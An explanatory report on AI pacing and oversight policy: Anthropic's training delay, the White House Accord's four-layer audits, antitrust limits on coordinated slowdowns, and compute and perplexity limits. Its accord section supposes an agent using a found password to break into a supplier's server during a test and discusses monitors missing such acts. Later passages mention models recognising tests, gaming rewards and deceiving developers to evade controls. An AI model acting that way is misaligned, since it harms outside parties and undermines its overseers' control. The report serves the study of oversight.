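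The embedded evaluators could settle much of the question by reporting when the plan changed and which work stopped, and by checking whether anyone used a new model for capability research during its 14 days. Tech Trenches notes that Amodei says an evaluator could judge which research counts as safety work, but does not say that anyone checks the 14 days or logs which jobs use the new model.

Anthropic also decides when its security and alignment are good enough to resume training. Outsiders cannot tell in advance what result would extend the delay, so resuming in January would not show that the company had met a standard. Anthropic could easily answer this objection by publishing the standard before it resumes.

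Amodei accepts part of the criticism. He writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", and offers Anthropic's voluntary steps as a start on rules he wants Congress to impose on everyone. Tech Trenches calls that statement the best argument against his own experiment. A fairer criticism is that the experiment can show whether a waiting period is workable, but not that Anthropic would keep to one that became expensive.

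### Does a race to the top speed up the race?

Amodei expects Anthropic to influence the industry by competing for recruits and by publishing safety techniques that other companies can adopt and risk analyses that help society oversee AI companies. He denies that this race to the top means rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

OpenAI committed to embedded evaluators after Anthropic did, which is the clearest recent example of one company copying another. Anthropic's example may not have been the main cause, though, because OpenAI was also trying to recover from the Hugging Face attack. Mowshowitz praises both commitments but says neither company has delivered the full employee-like access it promised, because both have intellectual property to protect.

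Mowshowitz's deeper objection is that a company setting an example from the front of the race also pushes its rivals to build stronger models, and Mowshowitz thinks that even the best current safety practice is "woefully inadequate". Amodei admits the tension. He also says the strategy works from second place, though less powerfully, which Mowshowitz takes as a reason to doubt that Anthropic needs to be in front.

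Others object to Anthropic building AI at all. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) quotes the AI safety commentator Liron Shapira, who said that a safety-minded company that builds AI makes it seem acceptable for anybody to build it. From the opposite side, David Sacks, who advises President Trump on technology, accused Anthropic in 2025 of spreading fear to win regulation that would favour it. In 2026 he argued that if Amodei truly thinks AI could end humanity, he has no business running the company. Albergotti, who has covered the industry for years, concluded that Anthropic's leaders are sincerely concerned.

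Amodei replies to both that the danger depends on how companies build AI, so a careful company can reduce it by taking part. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of how Amodei would know when to stop.

RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, illustrates the argument with hypothetical numbers. In the example, AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic builds it first and a 60% chance if anyone else does. With three equally placed companies, Anthropic has a one in three chance of being first, so its participation raises the overall chance of a good outcome from 60% to about 67%. That gain disappears if its participation speeds up the race enough to lower everyone's chances by seven points. Nobody has measured either effect. Slowing down would improve the balance, because Anthropic could then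 stay in the race while speeding it up less.

### The China objection

President Trump responded to the September campaign for pacing by saying "whoever wins AI, wins." On this view, if American companies slow down, Chinese ones will overtake them. Chinese companies released new flagship models nearly every month in 2026, and on one index Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 0.6 points behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Freedom Bunker. Amodei says the American lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months.

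Amodei agrees with part of the objection, and it is one of his reasons for rejecting a full pause. But he thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back, chiefly controls on exports of advanced chips. He would keep those controls while seeking a safety agreement with China, and he welcomed the White House's decision to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

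His answer works for a single six-week delay, which uses an eighth to a quarter of a lead of six to 12 months. But the "extra year or two" that he hopes to spend on alignment is longer than the whole lead, so the United States could not safely take that much time unless China also slowed down, by agreement or because it lacked chips. His larger plan therefore depends on his third step, which is the one American companies control least.

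A Chinese company that copied Anthropic's weights would erase the lead at once, so spending six weeks protecting them could preserve more of the lead than the delay loses. RogerDearnaley suspects that Chinese developers are falling behind because American companies have made it harder to train new models on their models' outputs. If so, slower American progress would slow Chinese developers too, and the lead would shrink by less than the length of the delay.

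## The White House Accord of September 2026

The second step of Amodei's plan, common standards and limits on speed for companies in democratic countries, would probably need Washington's support. On September 29, 2026, President Trump met technology executives over lunch at the White House and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six of them. The accord covers standards but not limits on speed. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official name for AI, and Trump ordered federal agencies to adopt the term the same day.

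The six signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists others who attended without signing, including Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Lisa Su of the chip maker AMD, and Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of Palantir. It is unclear why they did not sign. Training frontier models is not the main business of AMD or Palantir, but Microsoft and Amazon train their own large models. Amazon, Microsoft and Palantir had joined the voluntary AI commitments that the Biden administration collected in 2023, so they don't seem to object to such promises on principle.

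Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei, who had called for a slowdown 17 days earlier, told reporters that how to address the risks "is still under discussion", according to WSVN's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

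### Four layers and two deadlines

The American Presidency Project holds the text, which fits on one page, and The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of it. It opens with the principle that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely. Huang had taken much the same position at Dumfries House that month, as an argument against a coordinated pause. Each company then commits to four layers of controls and audits:

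1. **Internal controls** monitor what a model can do and how well aligned it is, during training and after release. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from gaining unintended access to computer systems.
2. **An internal team** checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. **An independent external auditor or evaluator** assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
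4. **An independent committee of the board** receives reports from the people who run the controls and from the internal and external checkers, and makes sure that problems get fixed.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. They accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

Some signatories had already done or promised part of this. Anthropic, for example, began hosting METR's embedded evaluators two weeks after the accord, under a promise it had made before it. xAI and Meta, which each got a D in the 2025 AI Safety Index, probably have to change more to comply.

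The accord itself set no deadlines. On December 3, members of the administration's AI task force met the six companies and announced some, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026):

| Layer | By December 31, 2026 | By January 31, 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a process for putting them in place | Have "minimum internal standards" for them |
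| Internal team | Form it | |
| External auditor | Hire one | |
| Board committee | | "Aim" to hold a meeting to review compliance |

The companies therefore have to hire auditors up to a month before they need any standards for the auditors to check. The board committees could also review compliance on the day the standards are due, with little evidence from an auditor. The first reviews may show little more than that the teams exist.

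### One break-in and four places to stall

After the lunch, a reporter asked Trump who should be accountable when an AI agent commits a crime such as hacking, according to Roll Call's *Press Gaggle* (2026). The accord does not assign legal responsibility, but it describes who inside a company should find the problem and act on it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the clause on unintended access follows incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed.

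Suppose a company plans to launch a model in three weeks. During a coding test, an agent finds a supplier's password in an old file, logs in to the supplier's server and copies data that helps it finish the task.

Under the internal controls, a monitor should flag the login. This fails if the monitor does not cover that test or if the engineer on call mistakes the login for normal traffic. OpenAI's monitors, for example, did not cover its cybersecurity tests in July 2026.

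The internal team should then find out why the agent did it. The quick fix is to delete the password, but the model will still use the next one it finds. A similar repair at OpenAI in July lasted only a day. The accord does not specify who decides whether a problem is fixed. If the team reports to the executive in charge of the launch, it will be tempted to settle for the quick fix.

The external audit might not happen until after the launch, because the accord does not specify when or how often audits take place. Even an audit before the launch would have a narrow scope. The monitor flagged the login, an engineer responded within the time the company's rules allow, and the internal team closed the case, so the auditor could truthfully report that the controls operated as intended without judging whether the model is fit to release.

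The board committee has the best chance of stopping the launch, because its directors hear from three groups and no single manager can easily keep bad news from them. But the committee's duty is to make sure that someone fixes the problem, and it could accept a promise to fix it after the launch. Directors' independence also means less at some companies, such as Meta, where Zuckerberg controls most of the votes and could replace directors who got in his way.

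Even if all four layers work, the accord does not require the company to tell anyone outside, including the supplier, about the break-in. The government might find out through a separate voluntary framework, agreed in August 2026, that allows it to review frontier models. But the administration did not plan to publish that framework, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026), so outsiders cannot tell what it covers.

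The value of the four layers depends on whether each one looks for problems itself. Suppose the monitor misses half of all break-ins. If the internal team and the auditor see only what the monitor flags, the committee will hear about at most half of them. If the team and the auditor each search the full records and each find half of what the others miss, only one break-in in eight escapes all three. The accord lets the company and the auditor negotiate what access the auditor gets.

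### What can an auditor certify without a standard?

The accord does not set technical standards for what an auditor must test, name any auditors or create a way to certify them, according to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*. Financial auditors, by contrast, check a company's accounts against accounting rules that somebody else wrote.

An auditor can still certify that a control exists, that it did what the company said it would over a given period, and how it performed in a test. It cannot certify that the control is good enough, because nobody has agreed on a standard for that.

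The phrase "operating as intended" makes this worse, because the company decides what it intends. Suppose company A intends its monitor to catch 90% of unauthorised logins, and company B intends to catch 50%. If an auditor stages 100 such logins at each company, A's monitor has to catch 90 to be operating as intended, while B's has to catch only 50.

| | Target | Caught in the test | Operating as intended? |
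|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 90% | 85% | No |
| Company B | 50% | 55% | Yes |

Company A fails and company B passes, even though B misses three times as many logins. If customers or regulators care about the result, every company has a reason to set low targets.

The minimum standards due in January could solve this if all six companies adopt the same ones. The White House's phrase "minimum internal standards" does not make clear whether the companies will share one set or each write its own. Their regular meetings, or the industry standards body that some of them are planning, might produce a shared set. But the companies would then be writing their own rules, and any rule they all accept is likely to be one that the least careful of them can meet.

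Auditors could avoid much of the problem by publishing measurements instead of verdicts. Anyone who saw figures of 85% and 55% could tell which monitor was better, provided the tests were alike. However, Gan notes that the accord does not require companies to make audit results public. METR won the right to publish its findings about Anthropic without the company's approval, but the other five companies do not have to offer their auditors the same right. Each company also chooses and presumably pays its auditor, so an auditor known for harsh reports may struggle to find clients.

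The external audit still has some value. National Law Review calls it the most interesting part of the accord, because management should not be the only judge of whether its own controls work. An outside auditor who asks why a monitor does not cover a certain test can embarrass a company into extending the monitor, even if no standard requires it.

### Audits leave the race as fast as before

The accord changes nothing in the example of two companies competing for a prize of 100. A company can complete all four layers and still go fast, and breaking the promises carries no penalty.

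Gan reaches the same conclusion by applying the economic model of three racing companies to the accord. Each company can still choose how much computing power it uses for capability research, so each gains as much as before from speeding up, and the race does not slow.

In the model, audits can still reduce the danger by improving safety work. If audits led every company to spend 10% of its computing power on safety research instead of 5%, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 67.5%. The fall is modest partly because companies that feel safer raise the share they spend on capability research from 50% to 59%.

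Audits might instead make safety research more productive, for example by showing which methods fail. Gan's figures for that case show how much of the benefit the companies then lose by speeding up:

| Productivity of safety research | Probability of catastrophe if companies keep their old pace | Probability after they speed up |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 75% | 75% |
| 25% higher | 63% | 66% |
| 50% higher | 51% | 59% |
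| Doubled | 32% | 44% |

The companies give back 26% to 34% of the gain and keep the rest. Persuading one of the three companies to slow down drastically leaves the probability at 57%. Doubling the productivity of safety research would do more good, but there is no evidence that audits would improve that productivity by anything like that much.

The conclusion that the accord does not slow the race follows almost directly from Gan's model of it, which covers safety research but not monitoring or oversight. A board committee that insisted on a real fix for the stolen password might delay the launch by a month. If such delays became common, the accord would slow companies in practice, but it would slow the careful ones most because their auditors and directors would find more to object to.

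Fudenberg and Koh's work suggests that audits could also help by letting rivals find out sooner when a company speeds up. But under the accord, audit reports go to a company's own directors, so competitors learn nothing from them.

Outside critics have made the same point about incentives. Alex Pascal, who runs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society at Harvard, told the Associated Press that reducing the harm would take liability, regulation and "fundamentally changing the race dynamics". Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, questioned putting "so much faith in self-policing" after the recent hacking incidents, WSVN reported.

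### Could the accord become something stronger?

The case for the accord is that it is quick and adaptable. The companies are due to have auditors three months after signing, while a law might take years. National Law Review points out that detailed technical rules could also be out of date by the time they took effect. A few years of voluntary audits would show lawmakers which tests are practical.

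Londono (2026) makes a version of this case in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Londono considers the accord "in many ways a positive step" and likes its flexibility, including the freedom of companies to choose their own auditors. Londono also suggests that the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, might punish a company that publicly promised these controls and did not deliver them. But Londono finds the government's role unclear and doubts whether the arrangement will last.

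The commission has limited enforcement power. It usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement. Instead, it obtains an order against the company and can seek penalties if the company breaks that order. It would also have to prove that a promise was false, which is hard when the promise is to have "robust" controls or to "aim" to hold a meeting. It could easily pursue a company that never hired an auditor, but would find it very difficult to pursue one that hired a lenient auditor.

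Trump said on September 29 that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". On October 4, he announced a group of senior officials called the Super Intelligence Force, which is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, around the start of February 2027. Its stated purpose is to ensure that "America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Officials with that goal have little reason to welcome an audit that delays an American model. Still, the December meeting got the companies to accept dates, which gives journalists and Congress something specific to check.

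Turning the accord into law would bind Microsoft, Amazon and any other developer that has not signed. The six signatories might support this, since they bear the cost of the audits and their competitors do not. But the accord could delay a law, because opponents can say that the companies are already dealing with the problem, and Trump has resisted calls for new AI safety rules. Gan points out that a law that only copied the four layers would still let each company choose its own speed.

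The 2023 commitments are the closest precedent for how long such promises last. FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* reported that by the summer of 2024, companies had made more progress on security and on testing their models for weaknesses than on reporting publicly what their systems could do and giving outsiders ways to report problems. After Trump won that November's election, FedScoop asked 16 of the signatories whether they would keep their promises, and only some said explicitly that they would. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. If companies are again slowest to keep the promises that expose them to outsiders, the six companies will form their internal teams on time, and the external audits will be late or narrow.

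## Can rivals agree on a common pace?

The White House Accord left every company free to choose its own speed. Yet 17 days earlier, on September 12, the leaders of four of its signatories had publicly agreed that the industry should slow down. According to Berkowitz, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* at 10 a.m. An hour later Elon Musk, who had stayed out of earlier industry calls for a slowdown, wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work.

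None of them said how slow the industry should go. Altman said that pacing did not mean stopping, and that progress would stay rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. Almost any speed fits that description. David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down immediately, without waiting for the government, and wrote that refusing would show that the campaign was a bid to capture the regulators. But a company that slowed down alone would fall behind its rivals. To avoid that, the four companies needed a common rule, someone to enforce it, a legal way to agree on it and a unit to state it in.

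### A regulator without a government

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning a body of their own, which they tentatively call the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relayed a report by The Information that they hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents. It would also certify outside auditors, who have no agreed standard under the White House Accord. In late September a working group was still considering candidates for chief executive, and the companies had not said what the authority could do to a member that broke its rules. The report did not name Meta or xAI among the planners.

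The three companies first wanted a body under federal oversight. That plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. According to Business Today, Altman reportedly told OpenAI's staff that the industry would have to create the body without relying on Washington to lead.

The companies took their model from FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which polices American brokerage firms. FINRA is a private organisation, but it can fine, suspend and expel its members. Its power comes from the Securities Exchange Act, which requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join a registered association, in practice FINRA. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties on appeal. In 2011 a federal appeals court held that FINRA could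 not sue to collect its fines, but firms that want to stay in business still pay because FINRA can suspend those that don't.

An AI company that disliked a ruling by the Standards Authority could resign and carry on selling models. A voluntary body can punish a member only by taking away the benefits of membership. Those benefits might be large if big customers or insurers insisted on certification, but a company that never joined would have none to lose. Even without any power to punish, the authority could still be useful, because auditors could check companies against its standards.

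SEC supervision also protects self-regulation in the securities industry from competition law. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that the New York Stock Exchange's fixed commissions, which would normally be illegal price fixing, were immune because the SEC supervised them. An AI standards body without government oversight would have no such protection if it tried to limit how fast its members develop AI.

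### When slowing down together is illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade, and an agreement among competitors to produce less is a standard example. If three AI companies agreed to hold back their next models for six months, their customers would use older models for longer, and none of the three would have to cut its prices in response to a better product. A cartel would do the same and could call the delay a safety measure.

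American courts judge such agreements in two main ways, as Felstead explains. As a rule, they automatically condemn bare agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output, whatever the reasons for them. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harm. Courts sometimes use the rule of reason even for limits on output, for example in college sports, where teams have to agree on rules before they can compete.

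The rule of reason may do little to protect an agreement to pause, because it weighs effects on competition, not safety. A society of professional engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous structures. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978, holding that nobody can justify a restraint on competition by claiming that competition itself is harmful. AI companies that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making a similar claim. They might do better to argue that customers will not buy AI they cannot trust, so a shared standard enlarges the market.

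Felstead analyses four versions of a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023. Under the scheme, when a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, its developer stops work on it, and other developers stop work on similar models.

| Version | How it works | Legal risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each company decides for itself, under public pressure | Little, because there is no agreement |
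| Pausing agreement | The companies sign a contract to pause | Considerable; courts could condemn it automatically |
| Mutual auditor | Each company hires the same auditor and promises to pause if any company's model fails | It may still look like a joint limit on output, but independent, objective tests would help the companies' case |
| Legal requirement | A law or regulation orders the pause | None |

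If the Standards Authority's auditors could tell every member to stop, the Authority would resemble the mutual auditor. Sacks's dare amounts to pausing voluntarily, which is legally safe.

Even OpenAI's Charter could raise antitrust problems. It promises that OpenAI will stop competing with a careful rival that is close to AGI and start assisting it. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but the rival would presumably have to accept the assistance, and Felstead thinks the result might count as an agreement to restrict output.

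Other kinds of cooperation carry less antitrust risk. Felstead doubts that testing one another's models, sharing incident reports or building models together for safety research would raise serious concerns. The companies would have to leave details such as release dates and pricing plans out of what they share, because these can help competitors collude without a formal agreement. A 1993 law also protects joint research. It requires courts to judge research contracts under the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government can limit any damages to the actual loss instead of the usual three times that amount. But the law excludes agreements that restrict output, so it probably does not protect a pause.

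### Did the companies need a waiver?

In September Chris Lehane, who runs global affairs at OpenAI, said that Anthropic had proposed a limited antitrust waiver from the government to let AI companies coordinate on safety. Lehane said the companies did not need a waiver to work together on safety, Business Today reported. Altman also said OpenAI could address safety without waiting for legislation or an antitrust exemption. Neither gave a detailed legal argument in those reports.

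Lehane and Anthropic may both be right, because they may have had different kinds of cooperation in mind. According to Felstead's analysis, companies can probably test one another's models without a waiver, but an agreement to limit speed is much riskier. Amodei's essay proposed both common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, so Anthropic had more reason to want protection.

A reliable antitrust waiver would be hard to get. The Justice Department will review a proposed collaboration and say whether it intends to sue, but it can change its mind later, and states and private plaintiffs can sue regardless. Congress could offer firmer protection. In 2015 it exempted companies that share information about cyberattacks, and the Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for risks from frontier models. That draft covers information and assistance, so it might not cover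 an agreement to delay. Felstead suggests amending the 1993 law to allow pauses that are temporary, open to review and triggered by narrowly defined dangers.

Under the Defense Production Act, the president can also approve voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, which may shield the companies from antitrust claims. But Trump dismissed the worries behind the September campaign as a "hoax", so his approval seemed unlikely.

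Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, which is not among the leading companies, objected to a waiver because he thought a few commercially aligned companies in one country should not write the rules for everybody else. Whether a limit would protect the leaders depends on its form. A fixed ceiling on ability would give Cohere time to catch up, while a limit on the rate of progress might keep it behind permanently.

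### Limits on computing power

The companies would also have to agree on what to measure. AI companies usually want their models to look as capable as possible, but a company close to a limit would want its model to look weaker. So the measure has to make it hard for a company to understate its model's capabilities.

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the simplest candidate. A company can calculate it before training starts, and an auditor can check the figure against records of chips and electricity. But it does not account for improvements in efficiency. Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, so a limit at that level would not have stopped them.

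A fixed limit on compute also weakens every year as algorithms improve. If better algorithms triple what a company gets out of each operation annually, then after two years it could train a model under the same limit that would once have needed nine times as much compute.

A company could also get around a limit on individual training runs by building on an existing model and counting only the extra operations. To prevent this, the limit could cover all the compute a company uses to improve capabilities, as Gan's common rule does. The companies would then argue about what counts as improving capabilities. A project that teaches a model to follow instructions better could be described as safety research, product development or capability research.

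Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, tried to write a definition that would survive such relabelling. They would rather count some harmless work as capability research than miss work that speeds up progress, and their definition excludes activities that use little compute. They note that counting everything an AI company does would be simpler. But companies could not then move the compute freed by the limit to safety work.

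Anthropic has shown that a company can produce such figures. It calculated that 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development in one week of July 2026 went to safety, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). In Gan's baseline race, the equivalent share is 9% (5 points out of 55). But Anthropic decided what counted as safety, and one week is weak evidence about the rest of the year.

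### Limits on perplexity

On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different unit in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Language models predict text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. For each token in a test text, let p be the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Then:

loss = average of −ln(p)

perplexity = e^loss

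A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. Lower loss and perplexity mean better predictions.

Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's models on the company's own code. GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99, and GPT-4 had about 0.91. A recent model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at losses of 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be.

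Pachocki proposed a first limit that companies would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible condition for crossing it is a successor to monitoring a model's chain of thought. Because perplexity tracks general ability, a limit based on it doesn't require anyone to guess in advance which dangerous skill will appear. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) gives some independent support for this, finding that loss predicted how well a model did on other tasks, whatever the model's size. On some tasks, models did no better than chance until their loss fell below a threshold that was the same for all of those tasks.

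The main weakness is that loss measures only pretraining. Companies then use reinforcement learning to teach a model to reason, write code and act as an agent, and this can make it far more capable without lowering its loss. Kaplan compared the losses of OpenAI's models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reported these figures:

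| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Future models could also become more capable without breaching such a limit. In the AI Futures Project's *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) find it plausible that companies could develop a superhuman AI researcher from existing pretrained models through later training alone.

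Companies also measure loss differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose OpenAI's model divides a passage into 100 tokens with an average loss of 0.80, for a total loss of 80. If Anthropic's model predicts the passage equally well but divides it into 130 tokens, its average loss is 80/130, or 0.62. If companies had to stop training when average loss fell below 0.70, Anthropic would have to stop and OpenAI could continue. Measuring loss per character would fix this, but the companies would also need a shared test text, which Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily make.

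A company could also raise its model's loss on purpose. Larsen and colleagues imagine a very capable model that gives the letter Z a probability of zero. A single Z in the test text makes its perplexity infinite, so the model meets any limit. An auditor would notice that trick, but a company could hide a subtler version in its training data or in the way it splits up text. Auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps retrain the model briefly to bring out hidden abilities.

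Even honest companies would build up an "overhang" behind the limit as they kept discovering better algorithms that they could not fully use in pretraining. When the limit rose, or one company broke it, progress could jump. A thief could also steal the unused methods. Limits on compute have a similar problem, because a company can quickly switch its chips back to capability research. Larsen and colleagues still think the perplexity limit would do good if a reasonable third party judged compliance, because the delay would allow more time for safety work. They would prefer to combine it with a limit on new pretraining algorithms.

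Anthropic and OpenAI also disagree about whether pretraining is the right thing to restrain. OpenAI expects models with lower loss to be harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts that they can do more reasoning without writing it down, but worries that limiting pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores. Larger models behaved better in Anthropic's automated tests, with the misalignment score falling from 3.19 for the small Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. But Kaplan cautions that models are also getting better at recognising tests, so some of the improvement may not be real.

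### Limits on tested abilities

A limit could instead apply to a model's results on capability tests, which reflect gains from every stage of training. On the scores above, such a limit would have stopped o3 before GPT-4.5. But a test covers only the abilities someone thought to include, and it stops being useful once models can pass it. Companies justify releases partly by arguing that a model's abilities lie below some upper bound, and a test can show that only if the model still fails part of it, as *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* explains. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), reports that abilities in AI R&D, the area that matters most for self-improvement, are also getting harder to measure.

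A company could keep its test scores low by testing a model without useful tools, or by teaching it a skill only after the test. Tests of a finished model also come late, because someone could already steal the model or use it for research. Loss is better for planning, because a company can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

Under Kaplan's plan, companies would track scores on capability tests, check whether a model can evade monitoring, measure how much AI speeds up their research, host embedded auditors and wait before using a new model to build its successor. This combination is harder to game than any one number, but it gives a company more ways to argue that it has not reached the limit. Anthropic already hosts auditors and observes a waiting period, so it would probably have to change less under Kaplan's plan than under a fixed ceiling.

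Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed one of those measures, that developers report how much of their research AI performs. Infobae reported a first result, that Claude had led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development since August and had taken part in more than 90%. A company facing a limit on the share that AI leads could get around it by naming a person as the nominal head of each project.

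### OpenAI's statement of November 30

Eight days after Pachocki's proposal, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which sets out two principles for shared standards. The first limits how intelligent AI can become relative to people, though this limit could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if it were far beyond human understanding. The second requires a company to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before it passes each capability threshold.

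The second principle is an if-then commitment like those in existing safety frameworks. The first goes further, because it could hold back a model that had passed every safety test. But Altman and Brockman did not specify a level. They proposed basing thresholds on perplexity combined with other tests, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Perplexity can show whether one model predicts text better than another, but OpenAI has offered no way to convert it into a comparison with human intelligence.

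Mint's *People must remain in control of future* quotes Altman and Brockman as writing that, without shared standards, companies that take more care could end up "at a competitive disadvantage". They said OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September at a "real competitive cost", without knowing whether rivals had comparable standards. They also said OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control over the future, and that every frontier company should be willing to promise the same.

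OpenAI did not say how anyone would enforce the limits or what role governments would play. Outsiders also cannot verify its loss figures, because the figures come from private code. Embedded evaluators could confirm such figures for unreleased models. But OpenAI took some commercial risk by publishing its figures, and Anthropic responded with its own loss curve. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomed the disclosure as a real sacrifice and called perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several.

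A limit shared by American companies would not bind Chinese ones, although slower American progress would probably slow them too. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. This suggests that American companies could agree on a modest limit before China joined, but not that they could wait indefinitely for a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring.

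Hours before OpenAI published its statement, Amodei had proposed legislation. If Congress set the limit, no American company could escape it by leaving a standards body, and the companies would not break antitrust law by obeying it.

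## Laws that require safety work or could block a model

Congress has not limited how fast companies may develop AI, and so far the American laws that bind frontier companies come from the states. California's took effect on January 1, 2026, and New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027. The European Union's requirements have applied since August 2025. These laws require companies to publish and report a good deal about their models, but only the European law expressly allows an authority to take a model off the market.

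### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Most of its duties fall on those with more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The statute, which GovBuddy's *SB 53* prints in full, requires these large developers to:

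- publish a safety framework and follow it
- publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, including how far outside evaluators took part
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally
- report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury

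The law covers catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

The duty to follow the framework is the strongest of the four, because a company that ignores its own promise to hold a model back can now be fined. But each company writes its own framework, and the law does not define how much risk is too much. A company can also withdraw such a promise by rewriting its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Mowshowitz takes Anthropic's separate framework for California as a sign that companies will write one document for the law and another for themselves.

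SB 53's computing threshold may already be out of date, since Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less. The law also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so the models could still exceed the threshold if Anthropic's figure leaves those out. If they do fall below it, Anthropic does not have to publish a risk summary when it releases them. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the law's definitions, including the threshold, by January 1, 2027.

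### Why the Hugging Face attack did not count

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require actual harm: a death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, a death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, or harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

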